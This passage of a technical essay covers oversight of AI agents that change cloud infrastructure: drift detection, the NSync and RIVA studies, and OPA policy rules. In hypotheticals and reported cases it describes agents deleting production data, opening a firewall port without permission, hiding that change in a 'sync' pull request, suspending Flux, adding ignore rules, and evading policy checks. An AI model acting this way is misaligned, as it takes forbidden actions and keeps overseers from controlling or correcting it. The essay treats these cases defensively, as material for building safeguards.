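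Engineers also need a way to reach the broken system. When Facebook's backbone failed, its internal tools and emergency network access failed too, so engineers had to go to the data centres and get past physical security. In November 2025 Cloudflare's customers had trouble logging in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare product that was down. Cloudflare has since created backup access to 18 important services and practised using it with more than 200 employees.

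Deletions are the hardest to roll back. Atlassian had backups and lost no more than five minutes of any customer's data, but it had no tools to restore hundreds of sites together, and some customers waited up to 14 days. The script deleted the sites in 23 minutes. The first complaint arrived after eight minutes, and if the script ran at a steady pace, about 300 sites were already gone by then. Atlassian's monitoring had not raised an alarm because the script deleted the sites through a standard procedure. Atlassian took about another hour to connect the complaint with the script.

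Atlassian's main remedy was the "soft delete", which makes something unavailable but keeps it for a time so it can be restored quickly. In a later update, Atlassian (2022) also described a planned delay before deleting whole sites and a reduction in the number of services that can delete anything. After the February outage, Cloudflare planned an automatic cut-off that stops unusually fast or widespread withdrawals. An engineer had time to stop its clean-up task because the task removed only about 22 prefixes a minute and would have taken roughly another two and a half hours to remove the rest.

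### Loading the change in isolation first

Microsoft's other remedy for Azure Front Door is to test configuration changes where they can't affect customers. On each server, a main process loads new configuration and controls the worker processes that handle customers' traffic. Before October 2025, a crash in the main process also took down the workers. Microsoft first separated them, so the workers can keep using the old configuration if the main process crashes.

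Microsoft then designed an additional process called the "Food Taster", which receives no customer traffic. It loads each new configuration first and completes all the risky processing before returning a result. If the result is "Config OK", the main process loads the same configuration and passes it to the workers. If the Food Taster crashes, the main process never receives the configuration. Microsoft expected to have it running worldwide in January 2026 and then to bring delivery times back close to their earlier level. Isolation can therefore recover some of the speed lost to staged rollout.

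Unlike a preview, which only lists the change, this has the server process it, so it would have caught faults that no reviewer could see. The metadata of 29 October would probably have crashed the Food Taster, provided that the process also ran the background clean-up before answering. A similar process at Cloudflare would have crashed on the oversized feature file, and the network would have kept using the old file.

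A Food Taster would not have caught everything. Cloudflare's bug of 5 December appeared only when the software applied its rules to a request, so a process with no traffic could have loaded the new setting successfully. Google's policy record might have passed for the same reason, unless the test included a quota check. A Food Taster would also have accepted the deletion of 883 sites or 4,306 prefixes, since both were valid instructions that the software could carry out. Those two deletions are the errors that a reviewer with a good preview could have caught.

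For infrastructure managed with Terraform, the nearest equivalent is to apply the plan in a separate test account first. This would reveal some errors that appear only when the cloud provider creates a resource, but it works less well for faults in the data. Atlassian tested its script in a separate environment, but the customers' IDs didn't exist there. Cloudflare's test data didn't reveal that its clean-up task would request every prefix.

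### The outages that never happened

The postmortems cover only changes that reached production, because a change that a reviewer rejects causes no outage and nobody publishes a postmortem about it. The ten outages therefore don't show that previews prevent only a fifth of serious failures.

Suppose engineers at a company propose 100 changes that would each cause an outage, and the fault is visible in the preview for 80 of them. If reviewers catch 90% of the visible faults, they prevent 72 outages. The other 28 still happen, 8 from visible faults that reviewers missed and 20 from faults the preview didn't show. Someone who read the 28 postmortems would find that a preview could have revealed the fault in only 8 cases, or 29%. They might decide that review is nearly useless, because the postmortems don't include the 72 outages it prevented.

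At another company, engineers propose only 28 such changes, 8 of them with visible faults, and the reviewers catch none of the faults. This company would publish the same mixture of postmortems as the first, so we can't tell from the published outages which of the two companies Google, Microsoft or Cloudflare is more like.

Microsoft's protection system initially blocked the bad metadata behind the Azure outage of 9 October, but engineers later bypassed the block during cleanup. The public rarely learns of prevented failures, and would probably never have heard of this one if the engineers had left the block in place or cleaned up safely.

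The same problem affects the evidence on staged rollout. When a rollout stops after the first few servers, few customers notice and the company has little reason to write about it. In one week of spring 2026, Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of the system that runs its customers' programs. The release process may have stopped some of them early, but only a failure that spread would have led to a long public report. We should therefore expect staged rollout to have been missing or ineffective in many of the ten cases, as it was. Counting these cases can't show whether a company gains more from staged rollout or from better review.

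The sample has other biases too. The companies wrote most of the accounts themselves, and their statements about what would have prevented an outage are hard to check. The outages come from a few very large networks, where one setting can reach hundreds of cities in seconds. A company with two servers and one database is probably more likely to delete the wrong thing than to trigger a hidden fault worldwide, so a preview may help it more than the table suggests. Some large outages don't involve a change, so a plan would be irrelevant to them. Haranas' list for 2026 includes drone strikes on AWS data centres, a cable fault in London and a cooling failure.

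The postmortems are still good evidence for the narrower claim that a change can cause a worldwide outage even when an accurate preview of it looks harmless. One case is enough to prove this, and there are several. An organisation that relies only on approved plans has no protection against such changes.

To find out how many failures plan review prevents, an organisation would have to look at the plans it rejected. It could apply each one in a test environment and count how many cause a failure. That count would be too low, because some faults appear only with real customers' data or under heavy traffic.

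## What does drift detection notice, and does anyone act on it?

Plan review covers only changes that go through a plan. If an agent changes live infrastructure directly, as at PocketOS, the organisation can only find out afterwards. Drift detection is the usual way to find out, but it helps only if it picks up the change and someone deals with it while the damage is still small.

### Comparing on a schedule

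HashiCorp's hosted Terraform service runs scheduled checks called health assessments. Each one computes a plan without applying it and lists the resources that no longer match the configuration. According to KodeKloud, a training company, they run roughly every 24 hours. For the online shop with the open port 22, the report would show one drifted resource and the change that would close the port.

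According to HashiCorp's *Health*, if someone starts a Terraform run during an assessment, the service cancels the assessment and tries again in the next period. Configurations with frequent runs may therefore never get a complete check. Agents make this more likely because they can start runs all day.

The service also pauses assessments when the latest run failed or someone cancelled or discarded it, and resumes them only after a successful run. Suppose a reviewer at the shop discards an agent's plan to open port 22, and the agent then opens the port with a direct command. By HashiCorp's description, discarding the plan also paused the assessments that would detect the open port.

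CloudFormation compares the values in its template with the live ones when someone requests a check. AWS's *cloudformation-stack-drift-detection-check* describes a rule in its monitoring service that can start these checks periodically and whenever a configuration changes.

### Correcting continuously

The GitOps controllers for Kubernetes can remove drift as well as report it. Flux, one of the two best-known, compares the live system with the configuration files at a fixed interval and restores whatever differs. The recommended minimum interval is 60 seconds, and the example in Flux's *Kustomization* documentation uses ten minutes. At that interval, if an agent changed a firewall rule that Flux manages, Flux would restore the old rule within about ten minutes, whether or not anyone had read an alarm.

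Argo CD leaves manual changes alone by default. Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy* describes an optional "self-heal" setting that restores the declared version, with a default wait of five seconds before it tries again. Even with self-heal off, if an application's configuration comes from several sources, a change in one of them can trigger an update that also overwrites manual changes to the rest.

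An engineer can suspend Flux during an emergency, which stops both detection and correction. Both stay off until someone turns Flux back on.

### Reading the audit log

Cloud providers also log the requests that change infrastructure. Yang and colleagues point out that Terraform, the web console and command-line tools all call the same cloud interfaces, so one log covers them all. A program can search that log for changes made outside the Terraform pipeline without waiting for the next comparison.

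The log also records which account made each request and when, which a drift report does not. But if an agent uses an engineer's credentials, the log may show only the engineer's name, so the agent needs its own account to be identifiable. Amazon's Kiro, for example, reportedly used an engineer's permissions.

Most requests in the log change nothing. In the largest project that Yang and colleagues tested, the log for a typical case of drift held about 3,700 requests, of which only about eight changed anything. Entries can also arrive out of order. The log doesn't record whether anyone approved a change, so a program has to compare each change with the pipeline's records.

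### What each method misses

Like a plan, Terraform's drift report leaves out anything that nobody declared. HashiCorp's *Continuous validation* gives the example of a user account created by hand. If an agent gave itself a second account with administrator rights, the next drift report would not show it. Missing such an account is worse for oversight than missing a server, because the account could be used to make further changes. The audit log would show the account's creation.

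Declared resources also have settings that the comparison skips. CloudFormation checks only values that someone set explicitly, even when the defaults matter too. AWS's *Detect unmanaged configuration changes to stacks and resources with drift detection* lists other settings that it can't check, including passwords and the code of small programs that AWS runs on demand. An agent could replace such a program's code outside CloudFormation, and CloudFormation would report no drift. A stack (a group of resources managed together) gets the status "IN_SYNC" even if CloudFormation can't check any of its resources.

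Teams can also deliberately exclude settings from drift detection. In August 2026, Flux added rules that let it ignore one setting and still correct the rest. Flux's *Selective drift correction with ignore rules* (2026) warns that a rule without a named target applies to every resource in the group. The preview command also leaves out ignored settings, so reviewers don't see changes to them and the drift check doesn't report them. An agent that can edit the files can add such a rule, and the rule may be the only part of the change that a reviewer sees.

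A comparison can also miss a change that someone reverses before the next scan. If an agent opens the shop's database to the internet for 20 minutes, copies the data and closes it again, a daily scan can detect the change only if it runs during those 20 minutes. The chance of that is 20/1,440, or about 1.4%.

The last blind spot matters most for plan review, because it means drift detection can't catch a bad plan that reviewers approved by mistake. Once Terraform has applied the plan to encrypt the shop's database, the files describe an encrypted database and the new, empty database is encrypted, so there is no drift even though the orders are gone. The audit log would contain the deletion, but as an ordinary action by the pipeline.

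### How long a change stays unnoticed

If a scan runs every T hours and changes are equally likely at any time, the average time from a change to the next scan is T/2 hours, or 12 hours for a daily scan. The average is longer if most changes happen during the day and the scan runs early in the morning. For example, it is 17 hours if changes are spread evenly between 9:00 and 17:00 and the scan runs at 6:00.

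Missed scans add more. If each scan fails to finish with probability p, independently of the others, the average delay is

T/2 + T × p/(1 − p).

When half the daily scans fail because agents keep starting new runs, this comes to 36 hours.

A twelve-hour delay in detection may be acceptable for an oversized server, which costs a little extra in the meantime. If port 22 is open, the same delay gives an intruder half a day to get in. The agent at PocketOS deleted the volume in nine seconds, and even a scan every minute would have taken 30 seconds on average to detect the deletion. Faster scanning can't prevent such a deletion, so the organisation has to be able to undo it.

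PocketOS and DataTalks.Club learned that their databases were gone when their services stopped working, so they didn't need a drift report. Drift detection is more useful for changes that break nothing visible, such as an open port, a disabled log or an account with too many permissions. These changes can go unfixed for months, and a daily scan would shorten that time considerably if someone acted on the results.

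### NSync: an agent that updates the files

If a team decides to keep a manual change, updating the files to match can be tedious, particularly for resources that Terraform has never managed. In October 2025 Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, presented NSync, a system in which an agent does this from the audit log. It works as follows:

1. A program discards requests that only read information, along with failed attempts that someone later repeated successfully.
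2. A language model labels each remaining request as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching a particular resource. For example, a request to "authorize" traffic is really an update to a firewall group.
3. Fixed rules reduce the list to its lasting effects. If someone created a server and later deleted it, both steps drop out.
4. An agent edits the Terraform files, checks which resources still differ, and reviews its own edits before it finishes. It can also consult notes from earlier repairs in the same project.

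The researchers tested NSync on 372 cases of drift in five public Terraform projects, which ranged from 47 to 1,930 resources. They based most of the cases on AWS's own guides to routine operations, such as turning on monitoring for a server. To create each case, they applied a modified copy of the project from a separate workspace. The original project then no longer matched the infrastructure, and the modified copy provided the correct answer. A repair counted as correct if a Terraform plan showed nothing left to change, apart from adding newly found resources to the state file.

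The baseline was an ordinary agent with the same model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), the same log of changes, and tools for editing files and running commands.

| | Ordinary agent | NSync |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the first attempt | 49% | 80% |
| Correct at least once in three attempts | 71% | 97% |
| Text processed per case, in tokens | 0.69 million | 0.47 million |

The ordinary agent sometimes failed because it read the output of `terraform plan`, which treats the files as correct, and concluded that it should undo the manual change. NSync instead used a short report that listed only the resources with drift and where the files described them. On one of the projects, removing this report lowered the three-attempt score from 98% to 60%, so much of the improvement came from how the system presented the drift to the model. That model was already outdated by late 2026, and a current one might do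 better with either set of tools.

The 97% is too optimistic for production because the experiment had a modified copy that showed which of three attempts was correct, and a real team has no such copy. The first-attempt score is more relevant, and by that measure one repair in five was wrong. The cases were also tidier than real drift, because the researchers made every change with Terraform, so Terraform could always describe it. All the cases were on AWS.

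The most serious limit for oversight is that NSync treats all drift as something to keep. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and write that deciding which changes to reverse "remains future work". If NSync found the shop's open port 22, it would add the port to the configuration, so the drift would disappear but the port would stay open. NSync also drops resources that someone created and then deleted. This makes sense for repairing files, but it hides short-lived changes that a security team might want to investigate.

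### RIVA: drift detection with unreliable tools

An agent that looks for drift depends on tools that report the system's state, and those tools can be wrong without producing an error. CloudFormation, for example, reports "IN_SYNC" for a stack it can't check. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, in which a network change reassigns addresses, so a tool that tests whether server 1 responds contacts a different machine and reports that server 1 is healthy.

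RIVA, published in March 2026, requires evidence from more than one source. One agent picks a property to verify, such as whether a server is reachable. A second agent writes and runs a check, then has to check the same property a different way. The first agent may draw a conclusion only after a set number of different checks, normally two. For the shop's firewall, one check could read Terraform's report and the other could query AWS directly for the list of open ports.

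The researchers tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, Microsoft's benchmark of small cloud applications with planted faults. The agent has to detect that something is wrong, locate the fault or explain its cause. The baseline was a single agent that alternated between reasoning and using tools. All the agents used gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and ran each task five times. To simulate a faulty tool, the researchers made either the tool for reading logs or the one for reading measurements return nothing. The average success rates were:

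| | All tools working | Log tool faulty | Measurement tool faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one check (K = 1) | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, two checks (K = 2) | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three checks (K = 3) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The faulty tools hardly hurt the single agent on average, so there was little to recover from, although Abuzakuk and colleagues describe the result as a recovery from 27.3% to 50.0%. In some detection tasks the single agent did better without logs, because it concentrated on the measurements, which were easier to interpret. The faults did more damage in tasks that required locating a problem, where a faulty log tool halved the scores of both the single agent (from 22.2% to 11.1%) and RIVA (from 40% to 20%).

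The paper attributes most of RIVA's advantage with working tools to dividing the work between two agents. However, with only one check (K = 1), the same two agents did no better than a single agent, so the advantage seems to come from the second check. With three checks, RIVA never finished a task, because AIOpsLab didn't offer three different ways to check the same thing and the agents kept searching until they ran out of steps.

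These tasks are closer to diagnosing an outage than to comparing Terraform files with a cloud account, and the researchers call the benchmark too restrictive. People are also more likely to doubt an empty answer than a plausible wrong one. The experiment supports checking important properties in two independent ways, but a success rate of about 50% is far too low to rely only on an agent's report of "no drift".

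### Knight Capital: 97 emails before the market opened

A correct warning has no effect if nobody treats it as a warning. On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of its servers was running old code. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in an order against Knight, which settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

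According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, which required new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. The new code replaced a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and reused the flag that had once activated it. Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. No second person checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.

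On that server the flag still started Power Peg, which split each customer's order into smaller ones. Power Peg was originally built to stop once it had traded enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted them and did not retest the rest, so Power Peg no longer stopped at that point.

The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m., when the servers processed some orders for pre-market trading. An internal system began sending emails that named the order-routing software and the error "Power Peg disabled". By the market opening at 9:30, it had sent 97 of them to a group of staff. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

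Before the market opened, Knight had received a separate set of 212 customer orders for the opening auction. When Power Peg processed them, it sent millions of orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring screen didn't show the limit, raised no automatic alarm and couldn't stop the trading. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the growing position came from.

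Engineers then tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which reconciled those servers with the faulty eighth and caused them to run Power Peg as well. Comparing the eight servers before the removal would have revealed the one that differed, but afterwards all eight matched even though the fault was worse.

Knight had no Terraform files, but it clearly intended to have the new code on every server. The missed server was drift from that intended state, and comparing the two at any time between the installation and 1 August would have revealed it. The SEC concluded that either a simple double-check or including the emails in Knight's monitoring could have averted the loss. The order doesn't include the number of similar emails the staff received on a normal day. If there were hundreds, the 97 would have been much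 harder to notice than they seem in hindsight.

Knight's staff would have had to act on the emails as well as notice them. The SEC also faulted the firm for giving its engineers no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Someone who read the first email would have had 89 minutes to find the old code or keep that server from trading when the market opened at 9:30. After that, Knight lost about $10 million for each minute it delayed. An alarm like this needs to go to someone who is allowed to stop the system before finding the cause.

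### How long drift stays open

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how long organisations leave infrastructure drift in place. The available figures come from surveys, mostly by companies that sell remedies. Firefly's *The agentic era widened IaC's maturity gap* (2026) reports that 48% of teams change production outside their configuration files several times a week. One in five has no process for detecting or removing drift, and only 7% can remove it automatically within an hour. Firefly sells drift detection and describes its sample only as "hundreds" of practitioners. It also reports its main result on harm inconsistently. One Firefly page reports that 35% of respondents link drift to several costly incidents, while its *The State of IaC 2026* (2026) reports that a third link it to one such incident.

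The best estimate of response time comes from a related field, the configuration of security tools. Reach Security (2026), another vendor, surveyed organisations and found that on average they reviewed these settings 6.5 times a month and took 8.3 days to fix a problem once they had found it. BetaNews' *Cloud misconfigurations take an average 25 days to fix* (2021) reports an older average of 25 days, and 149 days for load balancers. None of these repair times is specific to drift, but all are much longer than the interval between scans.

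If drift takes 8.3 days to fix after a daily scan finds it, it lasts about 8.8 days. Detecting it instantly would shorten this by only 6%, while fixing it within a day of detection would shorten it by 83%. A team with daily scans should therefore work on fixing drift faster before it tries to detect drift faster.

Other security surveys show a similar delay between detecting a problem and acting on it. In the SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (2026), 68% of organisations detect attacks on user accounts within 24 hours, but only 55% contain them in that time. Cloud Security Alliance's *Over 80% of organizations that miss 24-hour patch window report security incidents* (2026) found that only 9% fix serious vulnerabilities in production within 24 hours. Nearly half of the organisations that had suffered an incident in production said it involved a flaw their security team already knew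 about.

Alert fatigue probably explains part of the delay, because drift reports contain many harmless entries. CloudFormation, for example, can report drift when the template specifies 1024 MB and the live setting is 1 GB. It can also report a default value as a manual addition. An engineer who has investigated ten such reports has good reason to expect the eleventh to be harmless too.

Old drift can also hide new drift. CloudFormation marks a whole stack as "DRIFTED" if even one resource differs. If the shop's stack has had that status for a month because of a memory setting, the status won't change when someone opens port 22. The team would have to open the detailed report and notice a new line. Clearing harmless drift is worth the effort because the status will then change when new drift appears.

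Clearing alarms quickly may not help if teams choose the wrong ones. SecuritySenses' *New Research Finds Configuration Drift is Driving Cybersecurity Incidents*, a press text about the Reach Security survey, reports that sectors with faster fixes did not have fewer breaches. It suggests that alert fatigue and targets that reward activity push teams towards easy, low-impact fixes. The survey can't establish this, because sectors that are attacked more often may also have learned to respond faster. But a team that counts closed alarms does give its engineers a reason to fix easy problems, such as a memory setting, before more important ones, such as a firewall change.

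HashiCorp recommends turning on drift detection everywhere and notifying the team that owns the resources, which then decides what to do. It also accepts that a team may check only some configurations, because fixing every instance of drift creates work. Each workspace needs its own notification setup, so a team can run drift detection without ever receiving a notification.

An organisation can easily test whether anyone responds to drift by having someone make a harmless manual change, such as adding a label to a server, and record how long it takes for a colleague to ask about it. If nobody has asked after two weeks, a real change would probably have gone unanswered too.

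### Should software undo drift automatically?

Automatic reconciliation reverts a change without waiting for a person. With Flux set to reconcile every ten minutes, an unapproved change lasts about five minutes on average, compared with almost nine days in the estimate above. It also works at night and isn't subject to alert fatigue. These are strong reasons to use it for settings that nobody should change by hand, such as public access to a database.

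A controller that automatically corrects drift will undo emergency repairs along with unapproved changes, because it can't distinguish between them. AWS's *Safely Handle Configuration Drift with CloudFormation Drift-Aware Change Sets* gives the example of an engineer who ends an outage by raising a program's memory from 128 to 512 MB in the web console. A controller that corrected drift every ten minutes would reset the memory to 128 MB, and the outage would return.

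Without automatic correction, the same thing can happen more slowly. In AWS's example, a colleague who doesn't know about the repair later deploys a template with 256 MB. An ordinary change set would show an increase from 128 to 256 MB, although the deployment would actually cut the allocation from 512 to 256 MB. A drift-aware change set would show the cut, so the colleague could cancel the deployment and put 512 MB in the template.

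AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets* lists more than two dozen resource types for which drift-aware change sets fall back to comparing templates. These change sets can also remove a permission that another team properly attached through its own stack, because the permission appears as drift in the first stack. But if a deployment fails, they restore resources to their live settings from just before it, so an emergency repair already in place survives.

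Two automatic systems can also undo each other's work when both are following their settings. Flux's post on ignore rules describes a small Kubernetes cluster in which the files specified many copies of an application, while an autoscaler, which adjusts the number to demand, set it much lower. At each interval Flux raised the number, and the cluster ran out of room and added a machine. The autoscaler then lowered the number, leaving the machine idle, and the cluster removed it. The cycle repeated until it became a SEV2 incident, the second most serious kind on many companies' scales.

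Ignore rules solve this by letting the autoscaler set the number of copies. But Flux then won't correct that number if an agent sets it to zero. Flux may also fail to apply an approved change to the number in the files, because it leaves an ignored setting alone when another program controls it.

Automatic correction can't restore data. In another of AWS's examples, someone accidentally deletes a storage area for logs, and a drift-aware change set re-creates it with the right settings but none of the old logs. If a controller did this within minutes, before anyone looked, the next drift report would show nothing wrong. A team that uses automatic correction should therefore record every correction and raise an alarm whenever something that holds data is re-created. Automation can also fail to repair its own mistakes, as AWS's DynamoDB system did in October 2025.

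The sensible response to drift depends on the type of setting. A controller can restore firewall rules and permissions immediately, since an engineer who needs an exception can add it to the configuration files. For memory, capacity and similar settings that people adjust during an outage, an alarm is better than automatic restoration. Anyone who suspends the controller in an emergency should set a time for it to resume.

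With continuous reconciliation, the controller also applies whatever someone merges, usually without showing anyone a plan first. By default, Argo CD keeps live resources that are no longer in the files. Even with automatic deletion turned on, it won't delete all of an application's resources, which would help if an agent emptied a folder by mistake. But Argo CD's rollback doesn't work while automatic updates are on, so an engineer has to reverse the change in the files or turn off automatic updates before rolling back.

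### When the same agent causes and repairs drift

Suppose an agent, rather than the on-call engineer, opened port 22 at night to fix the shop's slow checkout page and left it open. In the morning, the drift alarm also goes to an agent, perhaps the same one, with instructions to remove the drift. The agent can clear the alarm either by closing the port or by adding the open port to the configuration.

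If the agent updates the configuration, the reviewer gets a misleading pull request. The files now match the firewall, so the Terraform plan reads "No changes" and a summary computed from it would be empty. The agent might truthfully describe the pull request as "Sync configuration with live infrastructure". Only the changed line in the file shows that the shop now officially allows remote login from the whole internet. A reviewer who approves what looks like tidying up is approving a change that the agent made hours earlier without permission.

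Plan review can't reveal this, because a plan lists only future changes. The pipeline should treat such a request as a late request to approve the original change. It could use the audit log to show the earlier setting, the time of the change and the responsible account at the top of the request. The agent can prepare one solution that keeps the change and one that reverses it, but a person who neither made the change nor told the agent to make it should choose between them. This takes longer than letting the agent decide, so it is worth reserving for changes to permissions, network access and stored data.

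An agent may also find that its repair keeps disappearing because Flux reverses it every ten minutes. If its task is to keep the checkout page fast, it may reapply the repair each time, much like the autoscaler. Or it may correctly identify Flux as the obstacle and suspend it or add an ignore rule. No published incident seems to describe this, but the agent at PocketOS responded to an obstacle in a similar way by looking for another token. A team can guard against this by alerting a person whenever Flux is suspended or its ignore rules change.

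Agents could also help with the alarms that people neglect. With only read access, an agent could have read all 97 of Knight's emails as they arrived, looked up Power Peg and compared the code on the eight servers. It would still have had to alert someone with the authority to take the eighth server out of service before 9:30.

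## Can policy checks and AI reviewers do part of the reviewing?

An engineer who gets 200 plans a day can't read them all carefully, but software can sort them for her. A policy check applies fixed rules to each plan. A second AI model can read the plan and judge whether it makes sense.

### How a policy check reads a plan

Terraform can convert a saved plan into JSON, a text format that programs can read. The most useful part is a list called `resource_changes`. According to HashiCorp's documentation, each entry contains the resource's address and type, the actions Terraform will take, and the settings before and after. Settings that don't exist until the apply are missing from `after` and are marked `true` under `after_unknown`.

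Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source program that checks such data against rules written in a language called Rego. HashiCorp has its own alternative, Sentinel. HashiCorp's *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform* explains that the company's hosted service gives OPA the plan together with details of the run, including the name of the workspace (a configuration with its own state file and settings). Suppose an agent turns on encryption for the online shop's database and also moves a web server to a larger machine. A shortened version of the input would be:

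```
{
  "run": { "workspace": { "name": "shop-production" } },
  "plan": { "resource_changes": [
    { "address": "aws_db_instance.shop",
      "type": "aws_db_instance",
      "change": {
        "actions": ["delete", "create"],
        "before": { "storage_encrypted": false },
        "after":  { "storage_encrypted": true },
        "after_unknown": { "id": true, "endpoint": true } } },
    { "address": "aws_instance.web_2",
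      "type": "aws_instance",
      "change": {
        "actions": ["update"],
        "before": { "instance_type": "t3.small" },
        "after":  { "instance_type": "t3.medium" },
        "after_unknown": {} } }
  ] }
}
```

The shop has two rules. `deny` objects to any deletion of a database, and `auto_apply` lets a plan through without a person only in the test workspace:

```
package shop

deny contains msg if {
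    some r in input.plan.resource_changes
    r.type == "aws_db_instance"
    "delete" in r.change.actions
    msg := sprintf("%s would be deleted", [r.address])
}

default auto_apply := false

auto_apply if {
    input.run.workspace.name == "shop-test"
    count(deny) == 0
}
```

OPA tries the conditions in `deny` on each entry in the list. The database entry has the right type and its actions include "delete", so OPA adds the message "aws_db_instance.shop would be deleted". The web server has a different type and adds nothing. `auto_apply` stays false because the workspace is not `shop-test`. The shop's pipeline refuses any plan with a message in `deny`, applies a plan if `auto_apply` is true, and otherwise waits for a person:

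| Plan | Workspace | `deny` | `auto_apply` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the database, resize the server | `shop-production` | One message | false | Refused |
| Resize the server | `shop-production` | Empty | false | Waits for a person |
| Resize the server | `shop-test` | Empty | true | Applied automatically |

The run details also record whether someone narrowed the plan with `-target` or skipped the refresh. A rule can refuse such plans.

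### What the rules guarantee

If a policy rule rejects any plan that lists the deletion of an `aws_db_instance`, and every change has to pass through the pipeline, Terraform will never apply such a plan, regardless of how the agent described the change or how many plans came before it that day. The rules can't ensure that every change passes through the pipeline.

In the DataTalks.Club case, such a rule would have blocked the plan behind `terraform destroy`. But it would also have blocked the removal of a duplicate database that Grigorev wanted to delete, so he would have needed a way to make an exception. An exception for the address would have been dangerous, because the duplicate and the real database shared the same address. The `before` settings include the provider's ID, so an exception for the duplicate's ID would have allowed its deletion and still protected the real database.

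The guarantee covers only what the rule names. If the shop also kept orders in a DynamoDB table, its type would be `aws_dynamodb_table`, and the rule would let Terraform delete it. The rule also can't block effects that the plan leaves out, such as AWS deleting a database's backups along with the database.

The `auto_apply` rule depends on a name and doesn't check that `shop-test` is separate from production. At DataTalks.Club, the test and production versions of the course platform shared a state file, and at PocketOS, an agent working on a test system deleted production data. Automatic applies in a test workspace are safe only if the workspace has its own account and credentials that don't work anywhere else.

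### Mistakes in published rules

Rules are easy to get slightly wrong, and a faulty rule usually produces no error. Open Policy Agent's tutorial *Terraform* presents a policy that gives each plan a "blast radius" score. Creating a server adds 1 point, creating a group of automatically scaled servers adds 10, and deleting such a group adds 100. The policy authorises a plan if it scores below 30 and doesn't change access permissions. In the tutorial's example, a plan that creates three groups and a server scores 31 and fails.

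The policy gives no weight to databases, so the plan that replaces the shop's database would score only 1, for resizing the web server, and pass. The permissions check wouldn't work either. It checks for the type `aws_iam`, but the real types have longer names, such as `aws_iam_role`, so it never matches one. An agent could also get the large plan through by splitting it into two smaller ones.

HashiCorp's page on OPA has a sample rule that is meant to limit databases to 128 GB. It examines only entries that Terraform will create, update or leave alone, so it skips replacements. It also requires the size to be exactly 128 GB, so it would reject a 64 GB database. *Policy-as-Code Gates for AI-Generated Infrastructure Changes* (2026), a post on a personal blog, includes a script that summarises plans for reviewers. The script counts a replacement only if Terraform deletes the old resource before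 creating the new one. If a team reverses that order with `create_before_destroy`, the summary shows no replacements and no deletions. HashiCorp's documentation recommends searching the actions for "delete", which finds replacements in either order.

Nobody claims these teaching examples are complete, but people often copy such examples, and AI models probably learned from them. A team can catch this kind of mistake by testing each rule on a few saved plans that the rule should reject.

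### Unknown values

The most treacherous mistakes involve values that Terraform doesn't know yet. Suppose the shop wants no new server to have a public address. These two Rego conditions look equivalent:

```
r.change.after.associate_public_ip_address != false

not r.change.after.associate_public_ip_address == false
```

If the subnet determines whether the server gets a public address, the setting is missing from `after`. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* explains that a comparison with a missing value is undefined, even with `!=`. A `deny` rule with the first condition therefore isn't triggered, and the plan passes. A rule with the second condition denies the plan unless the setting is shown to be `false`, so it also denies the plan when the value is missing. This would block many harmless servers until someone states the setting in the configuration, where the reviewer could then read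 it.

*ARPaCCino* (2025) describes a system in which an AI model writes Rego rules from plain instructions. Asked to allow only virtual machines with four cores, the model wrote a rule with the condition `cpu != 4`, which doesn't reject a machine if its number of cores is unknown. The rule also checks only resources at the top level of the configuration and skips those inside modules, which are reusable groups of resources.

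Looking for unknown values by name doesn't always work either. A user on HashiCorp's forum found, in the thread *JSON plan output data missing?*, that when every setting of a server's disks was unknown, the JSON contained only `"ebs_block_device": true`. The setting `encrypted` didn't appear, so a rule that searches for it under `after_unknown` would find nothing.

### Research on finding and testing rules

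Someone has to think of each rule, and cloud providers have far more restrictions than any team can list. Zodiac, the tool by Qiu and colleagues that derives rules from public Terraform projects, started with about 9,800 candidates. Statistical filters removed about 5,600, and test deployments on Azure left 539. Of these, 29 (5.4%) were still wrong, and the researchers found 12 of the 29 only by checking the rules by hand. One wrong rule required certain virtual machines to name a source image. These machines can also start from an existing disk, but so few projects did this that Zodiac treated the usual practice as a requirement.

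These rules predict whether Azure will accept a configuration. They don't help with a change that works as written, such as replacing a full database with an empty one. To catch such a change, someone has to decide what the organisation never wants to happen.

Amazon has done the most thorough published work on testing rules. *ControlsDSL* (Alair, Basu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language for rules that check the settings of live AWS resources. AWS uses 397 of these rules and evaluates them more than a billion times a day. The language is limited so that a program can list every path through a rule in readable form and generate a test for each. For 86 rules that engineers had first written in Python or Java, the program produced a median of 30 tests per rule and a maximum of 2,406. Comparing the old and new versions of rules also exposed unwritten assumptions, such as that a certain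 list never contains duplicates. If a value that a rule needs is missing, the resource normally fails the check.

Even complete tests of a rule don't show that the rule covers every dangerous case. One example check in the paper rejects firewall rules that admit traffic from `0.0.0.0/0`, the whole internet. The ranges `0.0.0.0/1` and `128.0.0.0/1` each cover half of the internet, so a firewall that admits both is equally open but would pass this check. An agent might open both ranges without meaning to evade the check, because it received the error "0.0.0.0/0 is not allowed" and tried something else.

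AI models can write both policy rules and the tests for them. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) translates written access policies into Rego, then runs each rule on examples it should accept and examples it should reject. This catches many coding errors. But the system derives the rule and its tests from the same reading of the policy, so if it misunderstands a sentence, the incorrect rule will probably still pass.

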